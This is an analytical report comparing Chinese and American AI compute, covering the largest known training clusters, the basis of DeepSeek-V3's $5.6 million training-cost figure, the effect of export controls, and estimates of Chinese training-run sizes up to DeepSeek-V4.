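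American clusters have so far grown faster than this. The table's numbers are heavily rounded, but growth of exactly 2.5-fold a year would have produced a cluster of about 730,000 H100e by August 2026, and Colossus 2 was about 50% larger. Epoch AI finds that the record cluster size has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold a year. Power has also grown faster than the trend. If it had doubled each year, it would have reached about 850 MW in September 2026, including cooling, while Colossus 2 had about 946 MW for its computing equipment alone.

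### What analysts expected

Heim argued in May 2025 that export controls might hurt China more as clusters grew. He estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs.

His three-to-one ratio follows from the chips' rated speeds, which Epoch AI lists as 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the B200 and 752 trillion for the 910C. Epoch AI also lists the B200 at 1,000 watts and the 910C at 700, so the Huawei cluster's chips would draw 210 MW and the Nvidia cluster's 100 MW. Engineers would have to connect and maintain three times as many chips, using networking and software that Heim considered inferior to Nvidia's. Supply would also be a problem, because a single cluster of this size would have used half of the roughly 600,000 910Cs that Huawei made in 2025.

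Epoch AI expected China to remain at a substantial disadvantage in scaling AI for at least the rest of the decade, partly because Huawei's chips were spread among so many developers that none had enough for a frontier cluster.

The case for a narrower gap rests largely on electricity and construction. Pilz and colleagues expected power to become the main limit on cluster size, and American companies were already struggling to get enough of it. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) ranks China ahead of the G7 countries and their partners in energy, though well behind them in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* (Raymond, 2026) also reports that the capacity of China's data centers of all kinds grew from 32 GW at the end of 2025 to about 40 GW in 2026, and that the government plans to invest around 2 trillion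 yuan ($295 billion) in a national AI computing network by 2030.

The AI Futures Project accepted that China had a large energy advantage but didn't expect it to matter before the 2030s, because a data center needs chips before it needs power. It thought American companies could find enough electricity until then.

Chip companies were more optimistic about China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that China was "right behind us", according to Epoch AI, though he was lobbying to sell chips there. TechRadar's *Huawei throws massive 1-million NPU gauntlet at Nvidia and AMD* reports that Huawei's deputy chairman, Eric Xu, claimed the company's upcoming clusters would surpass Colossus.

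In an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire forecast that Chinese companies could build some of the world's largest AI data centers if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026. Exports have been far below that, and the reported limit of 75,000 chips per customer would give any one buyer slightly less compute than Horinger has.

### The largest known clusters

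The largest known AI cluster in 2021 was China's Sunway OceanLight, a scientific supercomputer with 108,000 processors. It had about 6,000 H100e, compared with 3,500 for Summit, the largest American system. Pilz and colleagues hesitated to include OceanLight because its processors mainly do the work of ordinary CPUs. By June 2022, the American supercomputer Frontier was more than twice as fast as OceanLight.

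The table combines their data with Epoch AI's later estimates. Figures through March 2025 use 16-bit speeds for American clusters and OceanLight, and later ones use 8-bit speeds. A dash means no public figure is available for that date.

| Date | Largest known US cluster | H100e | MW | Largest known Chinese cluster | H100e | MW | Ratio in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Frontier | 15,000 | 40 | Sunway OceanLight | 6,000 | – | 2.4 to 1 |
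| June 2023 | Frontier | 15,000 | 40 | – | – | – | – |
| June 2024 | Meta GenAI 2024a | 25,000 | 40 | – | – | – | – |
| March 2025 | xAI Colossus | 200,000 | 300 | – | – | – | – |
| June 2025 | Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 | – | Huawei Horinger | 19,000 | 42 | 16 to 1 |
| January 2026 | Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 | – | Alibaba Zhangbei | 32,000 | 169 | 15 to 1 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | – | Huawei Horinger | 41,000 | 87 | 19 to 1 |
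| August–September 2026 | xAI Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 946 | Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 | 14 to 1 |

The 1.1 million for Colossus 2 is Epoch AI's June 2026 projection for the start of July. In November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2 and supports the projection.

The missing Chinese figures make the trend before mid-2025 hard to judge. Pilz and colleagues withheld the identities of Chinese clusters to protect their sources. They gave only a combined total for March 2025, 110,000 H100e at each chip's fastest common precision or about 190,000 at 16-bit speed. One of those unnamed clusters may have been much larger than Horinger's 19,000. If it had 50,000 H100e, for example, the June 2025 ratio was only 6 to 1 and has since more than doubled.

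China's lag has probably grown as well. The largest American cluster passed 19,000 H100e between June 2023 and June 2024, so Horinger was one to two years behind when it opened in June 2025. A Google data center had about 80,000 H100e in August 2024, two years before Horinger reached that size.

The power gap is much smaller than the compute gap. By November 2026, New Carlisle had overtaken Colossus 2 as the largest site by power, with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is about six times Horinger's 170 MW.

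All these estimates are for whole sites, and a site may contain several clusters or serve many customers at once. Horinger's compute is split among three buildings in two zones, and the largest building has only about 40,000 H100e. Large American sites also run many jobs in parallel.

### Did power and building speed help China?

China's power supply has not yet led to larger clusters. According to Raymond's figures, China added about 8 GW of data-center capacity in 2026, nearly 50 times what Horinger uses. A shortage of electricity has also not stopped American companies from building sites of about a gigawatt.

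Horinger's construction history suggests that something other than building speed delayed it. Epoch AI's satellite images show crews clearing the land in October 2023 and the first building operating 20 months later. Another building was structurally complete by February 2025, apart from some cooling towers, but didn't start operating until May 2026. A chip shortage could explain the delay, although the cooling equipment also took time to arrive. In Tennessee, Colossus 2 went from no operating compute in early September 2025 to about 280,000 H100e six weeks later.

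Plentiful electricity can only partly make up for inefficient chips. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will add 37,000 H100e by early 2028 using Huawei's new Ascend 950s, which will need another 135 MW. At that rate, a gigawatt of computing equipment would provide about 270,000 H100e, a quarter of what Colossus 2 already gets from slightly less power.

### Announced and operating clusters

Chinese companies have announced much larger systems than they are known to run. The list below converts chip counts to H100e where the chip's speed is known. For Sugon, a Chinese server maker, each chip is assumed to equal a sixth of an H100, the average for China's smaller chipmakers.

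| System | Chips | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910B and 910C | 81,000 | Operating |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | Operating |
| Sugon, Zhengzhou | 60,000 domestic | About 10,000 | Operating |
| Alibaba and China Telecom, Shaoguan | 10,000 Alibaba Zhenwu | Unknown | Operating |
| Sugon Dawning 8000 | 100,000 domestic | About 17,000 | Exhibited in July 2026 |
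| Data center in western China | 80,500 Nvidia H100 and H200 | 80,500 | Planned |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperCluster | 524,288 Ascend 950DT | 265,000 | Announced for late 2026 |
| DeepSeek, Inner Mongolia | At least 160,000 Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Planned |

Huawei's SuperCluster would be by far the largest in China. Tom's Hardware gives its speed as 524 EFLOPS at 8-bit precision, about a quarter of Colossus 2's. Huawei probably can't make enough of the necessary chips to fill one in 2026. Epoch AI expects it to make only about 320,000 that year. CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, reports that a version with a million chips will follow in late 2027.

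The SuperCluster consists of 64 smaller systems called SuperPoDs, each with up to 8,192 chips. *From chips to systems* (Zhou and She, 2026) reports that the SuperPoD Huawei showed at a Shanghai trade fair in July 2026 had only 1,024 chips, about one five-hundredth of the number in the planned cluster. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute* warns against ranking the systems at the fair by size, because some vendors reported the size of the system they had brought, while others reported the largest cluster their design could support.

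China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls Sugon's Dawning 8000 China's first domestically produced supercluster with 100,000 chips, but Zhou and She say only that Sugon's technology is designed to support clusters of up to that size. There is better evidence for the 60,000-chip system in Zhengzhou, which China Daily reports is operating and serving scientific research. The Shaoguan cluster is also running, according to Quartz (2026).

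Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible. If the chips were as fast as Huawei's 910C, the cluster would have about 38,000 H100e, so it wouldn't change the record.

The plan for western China depends on restricted American chips. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports, citing a Bloomberg investigation, that companies there intended to put more than 115,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s into 39 data centers, with about 70% of them in a single complex. That complex alone would need about a sixth of the chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China by the end of 2025. Building permits are weak evidence that the companies obtained the chips.

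DeepSeek's new data center may eventually use about a gigawatt. It is expected to be partly operating in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. DeepSeek intends to use the 160,000 Huawei chips to answer users' queries and has no current plan to train models on them (TechNode, 2026).

### Could China have larger clusters that nobody has found?

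In 2022, Chinese operators stopped submitting systems to the Top500, the main public ranking of supercomputers, presumably to avoid scrutiny and US sanctions. Pilz and colleagues withheld their search methods because some Chinese websites had removed information or started serving malware after public reports cited them.

Researchers could easily have missed a large site. Horinger and Zhangbei together have about 113,000 H100e, only 6% of the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates were in China at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's June 2026 data included Zhangbei but no other site in mainland China, although Horinger had been operating for a year.

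Thin coverage affects the American figures too. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* estimated that its database covered 26% of the world's AI compute in March 2026. But it also estimated that few sites larger than those on the list were missing, because researchers had looked for the largest first. That reasoning is more convincing for the United States, where permits and company announcements are easier to find. Epoch AI estimated that coverage had risen to 44% by September.

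The evidence on whether researchers miss a larger share of computing power in China than elsewhere is mixed. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found 10% to 20% of the computing power in China, about the same proportion as worldwide. But they found only about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The rest of those chips could all be in small clusters, or some could be in a large one that they missed.

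A hidden Chinese rival to Colossus 2 is still unlikely. It would need 1.1 million H100e, about 60% of all the compute in China at the end of 2025. If it used Huawei chips as efficient as those at Horinger, its computing equipment would draw about 2.3 GW, nearly three times the average electricity use of San Diego. Satellite images would probably reveal cooling equipment and power lines on that scale.

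A cluster of 250,000 H100e would be easier to hide. It would need about 100,000 smuggled B200s and 290 MW of power, and would reduce the American lead to between four and five to one. But it would require about as much compute as the two largest alleged smuggling cases combined, all delivered to the same buyer.

Mistakes about known sites could matter almost as much. Epoch AI's June data listed Zhangbei at 130,000 H100e, four times the 32,000 in its *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026), published the next month. The two figures probably assume different chips. Epoch AI estimates from the cooling equipment that the site has 169 MW of power, which could run about 130,000 H100e of Nvidia's better chips but only 32,000 H100e of H20s. If the June figure was right, the American lead in August 2026 was about eight to one.

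### Large clusters abroad

Renting could narrow the gap more than any plausible hidden cluster. Epoch AI estimated that the DayOne Nusajaya data center in Johor, Malaysia, had about 280,000 H100e in January 2026 and projected that it would have 490,000 by October. Epoch AI doesn't name a user, and it is unclear whether Oracle's Johor cluster for ByteDance is at this site.

If one Chinese company could use all of DayOne Nusajaya, the American lead in August 2026 would be about four to one. If the October expansion finished on time, that lead would now be between two and three to one. The 14-to-1 ratio is therefore a fair comparison of the largest clusters in each country, but not necessarily of the largest cluster a Chinese developer can use.

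### Has China pooled its compute?

*AI 2027* predicted that the Chinese government would respond to its shortage of compute by concentrating what it had. In the version the AI Futures Project later defended, China holds 15% of the world's AI compute. In 2026 it begins to combine 10% of the world's total in one national project, and it nearly finishes in 2027. The leading American project has 15% to 20% of the world's total. Pooling would reduce China's disadvantage from five to one between the countries to two to one or less between the leading projects.

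China doesn't appear to have enough compute for a single project with 10% of the world's total. If the world stock reaches 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, such a project would need 5 million. Legal imports, domestic production and smuggling should give China about 3.6 million within its borders. Even pooling two-thirds of that, the proportion in the forecast, would give one project only 2.4 million H100e, or about 5% of the world's compute.

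No public evidence shows that such a project has begun. The closest thing to a national pool is the supercomputing network that includes Sugon's Zhengzhou cluster. According to China Daily, it links more than 200,000 GPUs, which would amount to at most that many H100e if none were faster than an H100. The network is also meant to give many researchers access to shared machines, not to assign them to one AI developer.

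China's new capacity is mostly going to separate owners. Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek each have their own sites, and regional governments are building computing centers too. By September 2025, Huawei had also delivered more than 300 of its previous-generation large systems to over 20 customers, CGTN reports. Tao describes the expansion as government-led, but government funding for many centers does not by itself give one laboratory control of them.

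Satellite images can't completely rule out pooling, because officials could order several companies to give one developer access to their chips without moving them or building anything new. But that developer would have to train across sites or use one cluster at a time. *AI 2027* predicts that most of the pooling will happen by the end of 2027, so it is too early to call the whole forecast wrong, but the start it predicted for 2026 is not yet visible.

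## What does DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million figure show about Chinese compute?

The $5.6 million figure, which DeepSeek published in December 2024, is a credible estimate of what it would have cost to rent the chips for the final training run of its language model DeepSeek-V3. The run used 2,048 chips for about 57 days, when China had roughly 400 times as much AI compute as those chips provided. The figure leaves out the research before the run and all of DeepSeek's other chips, so it is weak evidence of how much compute the company had and almost no evidence of the country's total.

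### How DeepSeek calculated it

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the $5.6 million figure by multiplying the number of GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
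| Post-training, which makes the model a useful assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Divided among 2,048 chips, the total comes to about 1,361 hours each, or 57 days. Pre-training took 54 of those days.

DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centers, so the $5.576 million is an estimate based on an assumed hourly price per chip, not a sum it paid. Epoch AI uses $1.50 to $3 an hour for the same kind of calculation, which would give $4.2 million to $8.4 million. Buying the 2,048 H800s would have cost about $51 million at roughly $25,000 each, which is about the price of an H100.

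DeepSeek also stated that its total excludes "the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a design to see how much difference it makes. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek staff, describes some of this work. Before training V3 with 8-bit numbers, the staff tested the method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. They tried each new technique on small models first, tuned it a little at large scale, and then combined the techniques in a single full-size run.

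The 5,000 hours of post-training also exclude the compute used to develop a DeepSeek model from the R1 series, whose outputs made up part of V3's training data.

### Could 2,048 chips have done it?

V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. The usual formula gives its training compute:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 9.6 × 10^9 seconds of chip time, so each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. (Dividing by all 2.788 million hours gives 3.3 × 10^14, but the formula covers only the pre-training tokens.) An H800 is rated at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, so the chips ran at about 35% of their rated speed, a little less than the 40% Dean assumes for a typical run.

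Zhao and colleagues report a slightly higher speed of 3.85 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 39% of the rated speed, because they include computation that the simple formula ignores. They count 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion under the formula. They also report that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, which matches the reported GPU-hours, though all the numbers come from the same company.

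The cluster was quite inefficient relative to its 8-bit speed. V3 did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 can process about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, but the run reached only about 17% of the chips' full 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* gives 23%, because it assumes a slower version of the H800 than the one Zhao and colleagues describe. At full 8-bit speed, the 2,048 chips would have finished in under ten days. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, did a similar calculation in January 2025 and also found the GPU-hours plausible.

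Communication between chips probably explains much of the inefficiency. V3 sends each token to eight of its 256 specialized experts, plus one that processes every token, and the experts are spread over many chips. Epoch AI calculates that sending the tokens to their experts over the cluster's network would take about 11 days if the chips did nothing else. Returning the results and making similar transfers for the backward pass could have brought the time for communication alone to more than 55 days. DeepSeek avoided this delay by sending data while the chips were calculating and by limiting how widely each token could be sent.

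DeepSeek published the model, so anyone can count its parameters, but nobody outside the company can verify how many tokens it was trained on. Twice as many tokens would have required twice the training compute. Epoch AI considers 14.8 trillion tokens normal for a model of this size and found no sign that the company had underreported its costs.

V3's design also makes its low cost less surprising. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters for every token and needs 2,448 billion FLOP per token, about ten times as many as V3. Meta trained it on about eight times as many GPUs as DeepSeek used for V3, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

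### What commentators confused

The $5.6 million figure became famous in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons at length before answering. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim* and Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* soon contrasted it with a figure of $1.6 billion, and the AI Futures Project wrote that the "real cost was probably closer to $1.6 billion". The larger figure is an estimate of what DeepSeek had spent on all its servers, so it doesn't contradict the cost of one training run.

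Neither number measures China's total compute either. The table gives rough values for the end of 2024 or shortly afterwards.

| Quantity | What it includes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | The training of V3 itself | 2,048 H800s for 57 days, or $5.6 million |
| Research compute | Experiments, failed runs and data generation, as well as the final run | Unpublished, but perhaps $25 million to $58 million for V3 |
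| DeepSeek's fleet | Every chip the company could use | About 50,000 GPUs, or 24,500 H100e, some still on order |
| China's compute | Legal imports, Huawei's chips and smuggled chips | About 800,000 H100e |

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which equal 2,048 H100-equivalents, or about 0.26% of the compute in China. DeepSeek could have done the same run if China had half as much compute or twice as much.

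### Research compute

The $25 million to $58 million range is based on how other companies divide their spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both Chinese companies disclosed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
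|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the Chinese companies' final runs from each model's training compute, as DeepSeek did, but with a range of prices and efficiencies. They matched each period of spending to models released about a quarter later, since companies do most of the work on a model before its release. If V3's final run accounted for 9.6% to 22.6% of DeepSeek's compute spending on developing the model, that spending totaled $25 million to $58 million.

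These shares are rough estimates. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training compute, and it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's disclosed spending seems to leave out chips it owns, so the share it spent on final runs may be lower than 12.3%. Final runs also use chips more efficiently than experiments do, so their share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending.

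DeepSeek may not resemble any of these companies, but it clearly did a lot of research before V3. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) reports that a team spent several months developing one important part of the model's design, a method for storing less data about the text it has already processed.

### DeepSeek's fleet

Patel and colleagues, who write for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, also put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them. They believe that in January 2025 DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. About 10,000 were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s, and DeepSeek had many H20s on order.

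Some commentators, including Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, described the 50,000 Hopper GPUs as 50,000 H100s. Stratechery guessed that Wang got the figure from a November 2024 tweet in which Patel had written "over 50k Hopper GPUs". If so, Wang's claim does not independently confirm the size of the fleet. Counting every GPU as an H100 also roughly doubles the fleet's compute. If the other 30,000 GPUs were all H20s, which have 15% of an H100's speed, the fleet came to about 24,500 H100e.

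V3's final run would have used a little over 1% of that fleet's annual capacity. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created and financed it, and the two companies used them for trading, research, training and answering users' queries. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 older A100s in 2021, before the export controls.

Patel and colleagues state the number of chips as a belief and are confident only that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on GPUs. They refer readers to SemiAnalysis' own model of the chip market for details. At about $25,000 for an H100 or H800 and $12,000 for an H20, the 50,000 chips would cost about $860 million. Other server parts, networking and the older A100s would have to account for the rest of the $1.6 billion, which is possible.

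Patel and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's large fleet to delays in the export controls. This fits the A100s and H800s, but the 10,000 H100s are harder to explain because the H100 has needed an export license since October 2022.

DeepSeek's own account of its hardware also suggests a smaller fleet. Zhao and colleagues write that V3's network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited it to just over two thousand. If DeepSeek had 20,000 H800s and H100s, it could in principle have filled the larger network. The estimate of 50,000 could be too high, or DeepSeek's chips may have been in different places or busy with other work, or some may have been bought too late for V3. DeepSeek would also have had a reason not to reveal restricted chips.

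A more recent number comes from a leaked transcript of a private question-and-answer session that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held with investors in July 2026. According to Tech Buzz China, the transcript quotes him as saying that DeepSeek had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series GPUs. Bloomberg then reported that DeepSeek had paused a further fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated about the leak. This makes the transcript more likely to be genuine, but it doesn't confirm the number of chips. "Allocated" may also include chips that Huawei had not yet delivered.

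If the number is right, the 16,000 Huawei chips provide 8,000 to 12,000 H100e, depending on the model. That is consistent with Liang's comparison to 4,000 Nvidia B200s, which equal about 10,000 H100e. The comparison is less accurate for training. Tech Buzz China estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does eight to ten times as much useful training work as one Huawei chip, so the 16,000 chips would do the training work of only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. It concludes that the Huawei chips could probably handle DeepSeek's current queries and much of its post-training, but finds no proof that DeepSeek used them to pre-train its newer model, V4.

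### Did the figure show that export controls had failed?

V3 shows that the first export controls had a large gap. Nvidia could sell China the H800, which had the same rated speed as the H100 but slower connections to other chips in the same server (400 gigabytes per second instead of 900).

DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slower connections between chips. They avoided a common way of splitting each layer across chips because it needs constant, fast communication between them. They also grouped V3's experts by server and sent each token to at most four servers. The chips still reached 35% to 39% of their rated 16-bit speed. The limit on connections made training harder but did not prevent a run of this size.

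The figure is much weaker evidence about the later, stricter controls, because V3's final run used only 2,048 chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 169,000 AI chips into China in 2024, more than 80 times as many. Even a ban that stopped almost all sales and smuggling could leave enough chips for one such run. Export controls can more realistically limit the size of training runs and the number of experiments a company can do.

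Zhao and colleagues' account suggests that the controls limited the size of the run. A full network of 16,384 H800s, running for the same 57 days with the same efficiency, could have done about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, eight times V3's training compute. DeepSeek might not have wanted a run that large, and the paper doesn't name the policies responsible. But DeepSeek would have had little reason to mention policies if it had all the chips it wanted.

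Investors also worried that cheap training would reduce demand for chips. TechSpot links DeepSeek's claim to a one-day fall of about $600 billion in Nvidia's market value. But extra chips are still useful when training becomes more efficient, because a company can use them to train a larger model.

### Was the figure false?

The GPU-hours are consistent with the model's size, reported token count and chip speed. Patel and colleagues call the "$6M" figure wrong, but they are objecting to its use as the model's total cost. They accept that it covers the GPU cost of pre-training and point out that it leaves out research and the cost of owning the hardware. DeepSeek had already stated in its report that the figure excludes research.

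The AI Futures Project argued that DeepSeek succeeded because it bought many chips just before the restrictions took effect, and that such successes would become harder. Those chips would have helped its research more than the final run, which needed only 2,048 of them. Older chips also remained useful for longer than one would expect from this argument. In November 2025, two years after the United States restricted the H800, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI was still training on it.

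### Later cost claims

DeepSeek gave an even lower figure for R1. A supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that 512 H800s trained R1-Zero, an experimental version, in about 198 hours and R1 in about 80. Preparing data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $0.29 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

This covers only the additional training that turned V3's base model into a reasoning model. Including the base model brings the cost to about $5.9 million, which still excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments on A100s.

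Before DeepSeek published these numbers, Epoch AI had estimated R1's additional cost at about $1 million, more than three times the reported figure. The estimate came even that close partly by luck, because its errors probably offset each other. Epoch AI assumed that R1-Zero generated 65,536 sample answers in each training step, while DeepSeek used 512, but R1-Zero's answers were probably longer than Epoch AI assumed, and its chips less efficient.

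Patel and colleagues argued instead that DeepSeek kept quiet about R1's compute because disclosing it would reveal a larger fleet than its public image suggested. The 512 chips DeepSeek later reported don't support that theory, but they don't rule out a large fleet either.

Much less evidence supports the cost claim for Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model that Moonshot released in November 2025. CNBC, as quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, cited one unnamed source who said the model cost $4.6 million to train. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that this was "not an official number" and that the cost was hard to calculate because much of it was research and experiments, according to *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (Lv, 2025).

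| Model | Claimed cost | GPU-hours | Who made the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $5.576 million | 2,788,000 | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-R1, starting from V3's base model | $0.29 million | About 147,000 | DeepSeek's hours, at $2 each |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | $4.6 million | Not given | One unnamed source |

At $2 an hour, $4.6 million would pay for 2.3 million GPU-hours, somewhat fewer than V3 needed. But the source gave no hourly price, and it is unclear whether the amount covers the base model or only the training that turned it into a reasoning model, so we can't use the claim to estimate the model's training compute. Moonshot confirmed that it used H800s, and one of its executives described the company as "outnumbered" by American rivals in high-end GPUs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s Moonshot claims to build models with fewer high-end AI chips* (2025).

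## How large are the largest Chinese training runs, and did they fall behind as forecast?

The largest Chinese training runs with public compute estimates used between 2 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26, or 14 to 23 times as much. Growth trends that Epoch AI measured in January 2025 implied a ratio of about 18 to 1 by mid-2026, so the known runs fit the forecast. The true ratio could be quite different, because there are no public estimates for the leading American models of 2026 or for the newest models from ByteDance and Alibaba.

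### Epoch AI's trend study

In January 2025, Epoch AI reported that the compute used to train the largest Chinese language models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021. For the largest models from other countries, it had grown 4.8-fold a year. At 2.9-fold a year, China would have needed about two years to reach the level other countries were already at.

Epoch AI started with 2,233 models that had a publication date and an estimate of training compute. It counted a model as Chinese if at least one of its developers had headquarters in China, which gave 485 Chinese models and 1,748 others. It then kept only the language and multimodal models that were among the ten largest in their group when they came out, leaving 49 Chinese models and 60 others. Epoch AI fitted a line to the logarithm of each group's training compute, so that the slope gives the yearly growth factor, and looked for a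 month when the slope changed. It found a change only for the Chinese models, in October 2021.

The estimated growth rates depend on the choice of fit. In a fit that does better on one statistical criterion, Chinese compute jumps in April 2021 and then grows 3.5-fold a year, compared with 4.3-fold for the rest of the world. This would put China 1.5 years from the level of the rest of the world instead of two. Using only the largest model at each date gives annual growth of 3.1-fold for China and 4.2-fold for the rest.

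Two years of 2.9-fold annual growth multiplies compute by about 8.4, so the ratio between the two groups' trend lines was about 8.4 to 1 in January 2025. That ratio then grows by a factor of 4.8 ÷ 2.9, or about 1.65, each year.

| Fit | China's growth per year | Others' growth per year | Ratio in January 2025 | Implied ratio in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's preferred fit | 2.9-fold | 4.8-fold | 8.4 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
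| Alternative fit | 3.5-fold | 4.3-fold | 6.5 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

The "two years" is also longer than a lag in the usual sense, because at 4.8-fold growth, the other countries had passed China's January 2025 level only about 16 months earlier.

### Other forecasts of training runs

In CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), Paul Scharre projected that the largest training runs worldwide could use about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so such a run would use about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Grok 4, released 28 months after GPT-4, used roughly 24 times as much compute. At that rate of growth, the largest runs would reach Scharre's projected level in 2028.

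The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) covers a nearer threshold, a training run of at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. By December 2025, the initiative's forecasters gave a US developer an 81% chance of reaching it and a non-US developer a 55% chance.

The 81% forecast is surprisingly low, because the threshold is only twice Grok 4's compute. If the largest run had kept growing 4.8-fold a year, it would have passed 10^27 FLOP before the end of 2025. Forecasters may have expected slower growth, or doubted that anyone could prove such a run had happened.

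The 55% looks too high if it depends mainly on China. Horinger, the largest known cluster in the country, would need almost a year to do 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilization, even if one developer had the whole site. The DayOne Nusajaya site in Malaysia, at the size Epoch AI estimated for January 2026, would need about 100 days. A Chinese developer would therefore probably have to train abroad. (The question also covers developers in Europe, the Gulf and elsewhere.)

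Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, have greatly underestimated the gap in training compute between the largest models from non-authoritarian and authoritarian countries. In September 2025, their median forecast for the gap at the start of 2030 was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range up to 2.7 × 10^26. In a June 2026 copy of Metaculus, the forecast for what appears to be the same question was 3.6 × 10^25. Grok 4's training compute already exceeded that of the largest known Chinese run by more than 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Only a few dozen people had made forecasts, and many may not have updated them.

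### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek published enough about its V4 models, which it released in April 2026, for outsiders to estimate their training compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the larger one, V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. The abstract mentions "more than 32T" training tokens, and the body of the report specifies 33 trillion for V4-Pro. The usual formula gives:

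6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The smaller model, V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

V4-Pro came out 16 months after DeepSeek-V3 and used about three times as much compute as V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Compute grew about 2.2-fold a year between the two models, slower than the Chinese trend and less than half as fast as the trend elsewhere.

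The formula leaves out some of the computation, and a correction of about 13%, like V3's, would raise the estimate for V4-Pro to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula also excludes all of post-training, in which DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, then trained a single model on their outputs.

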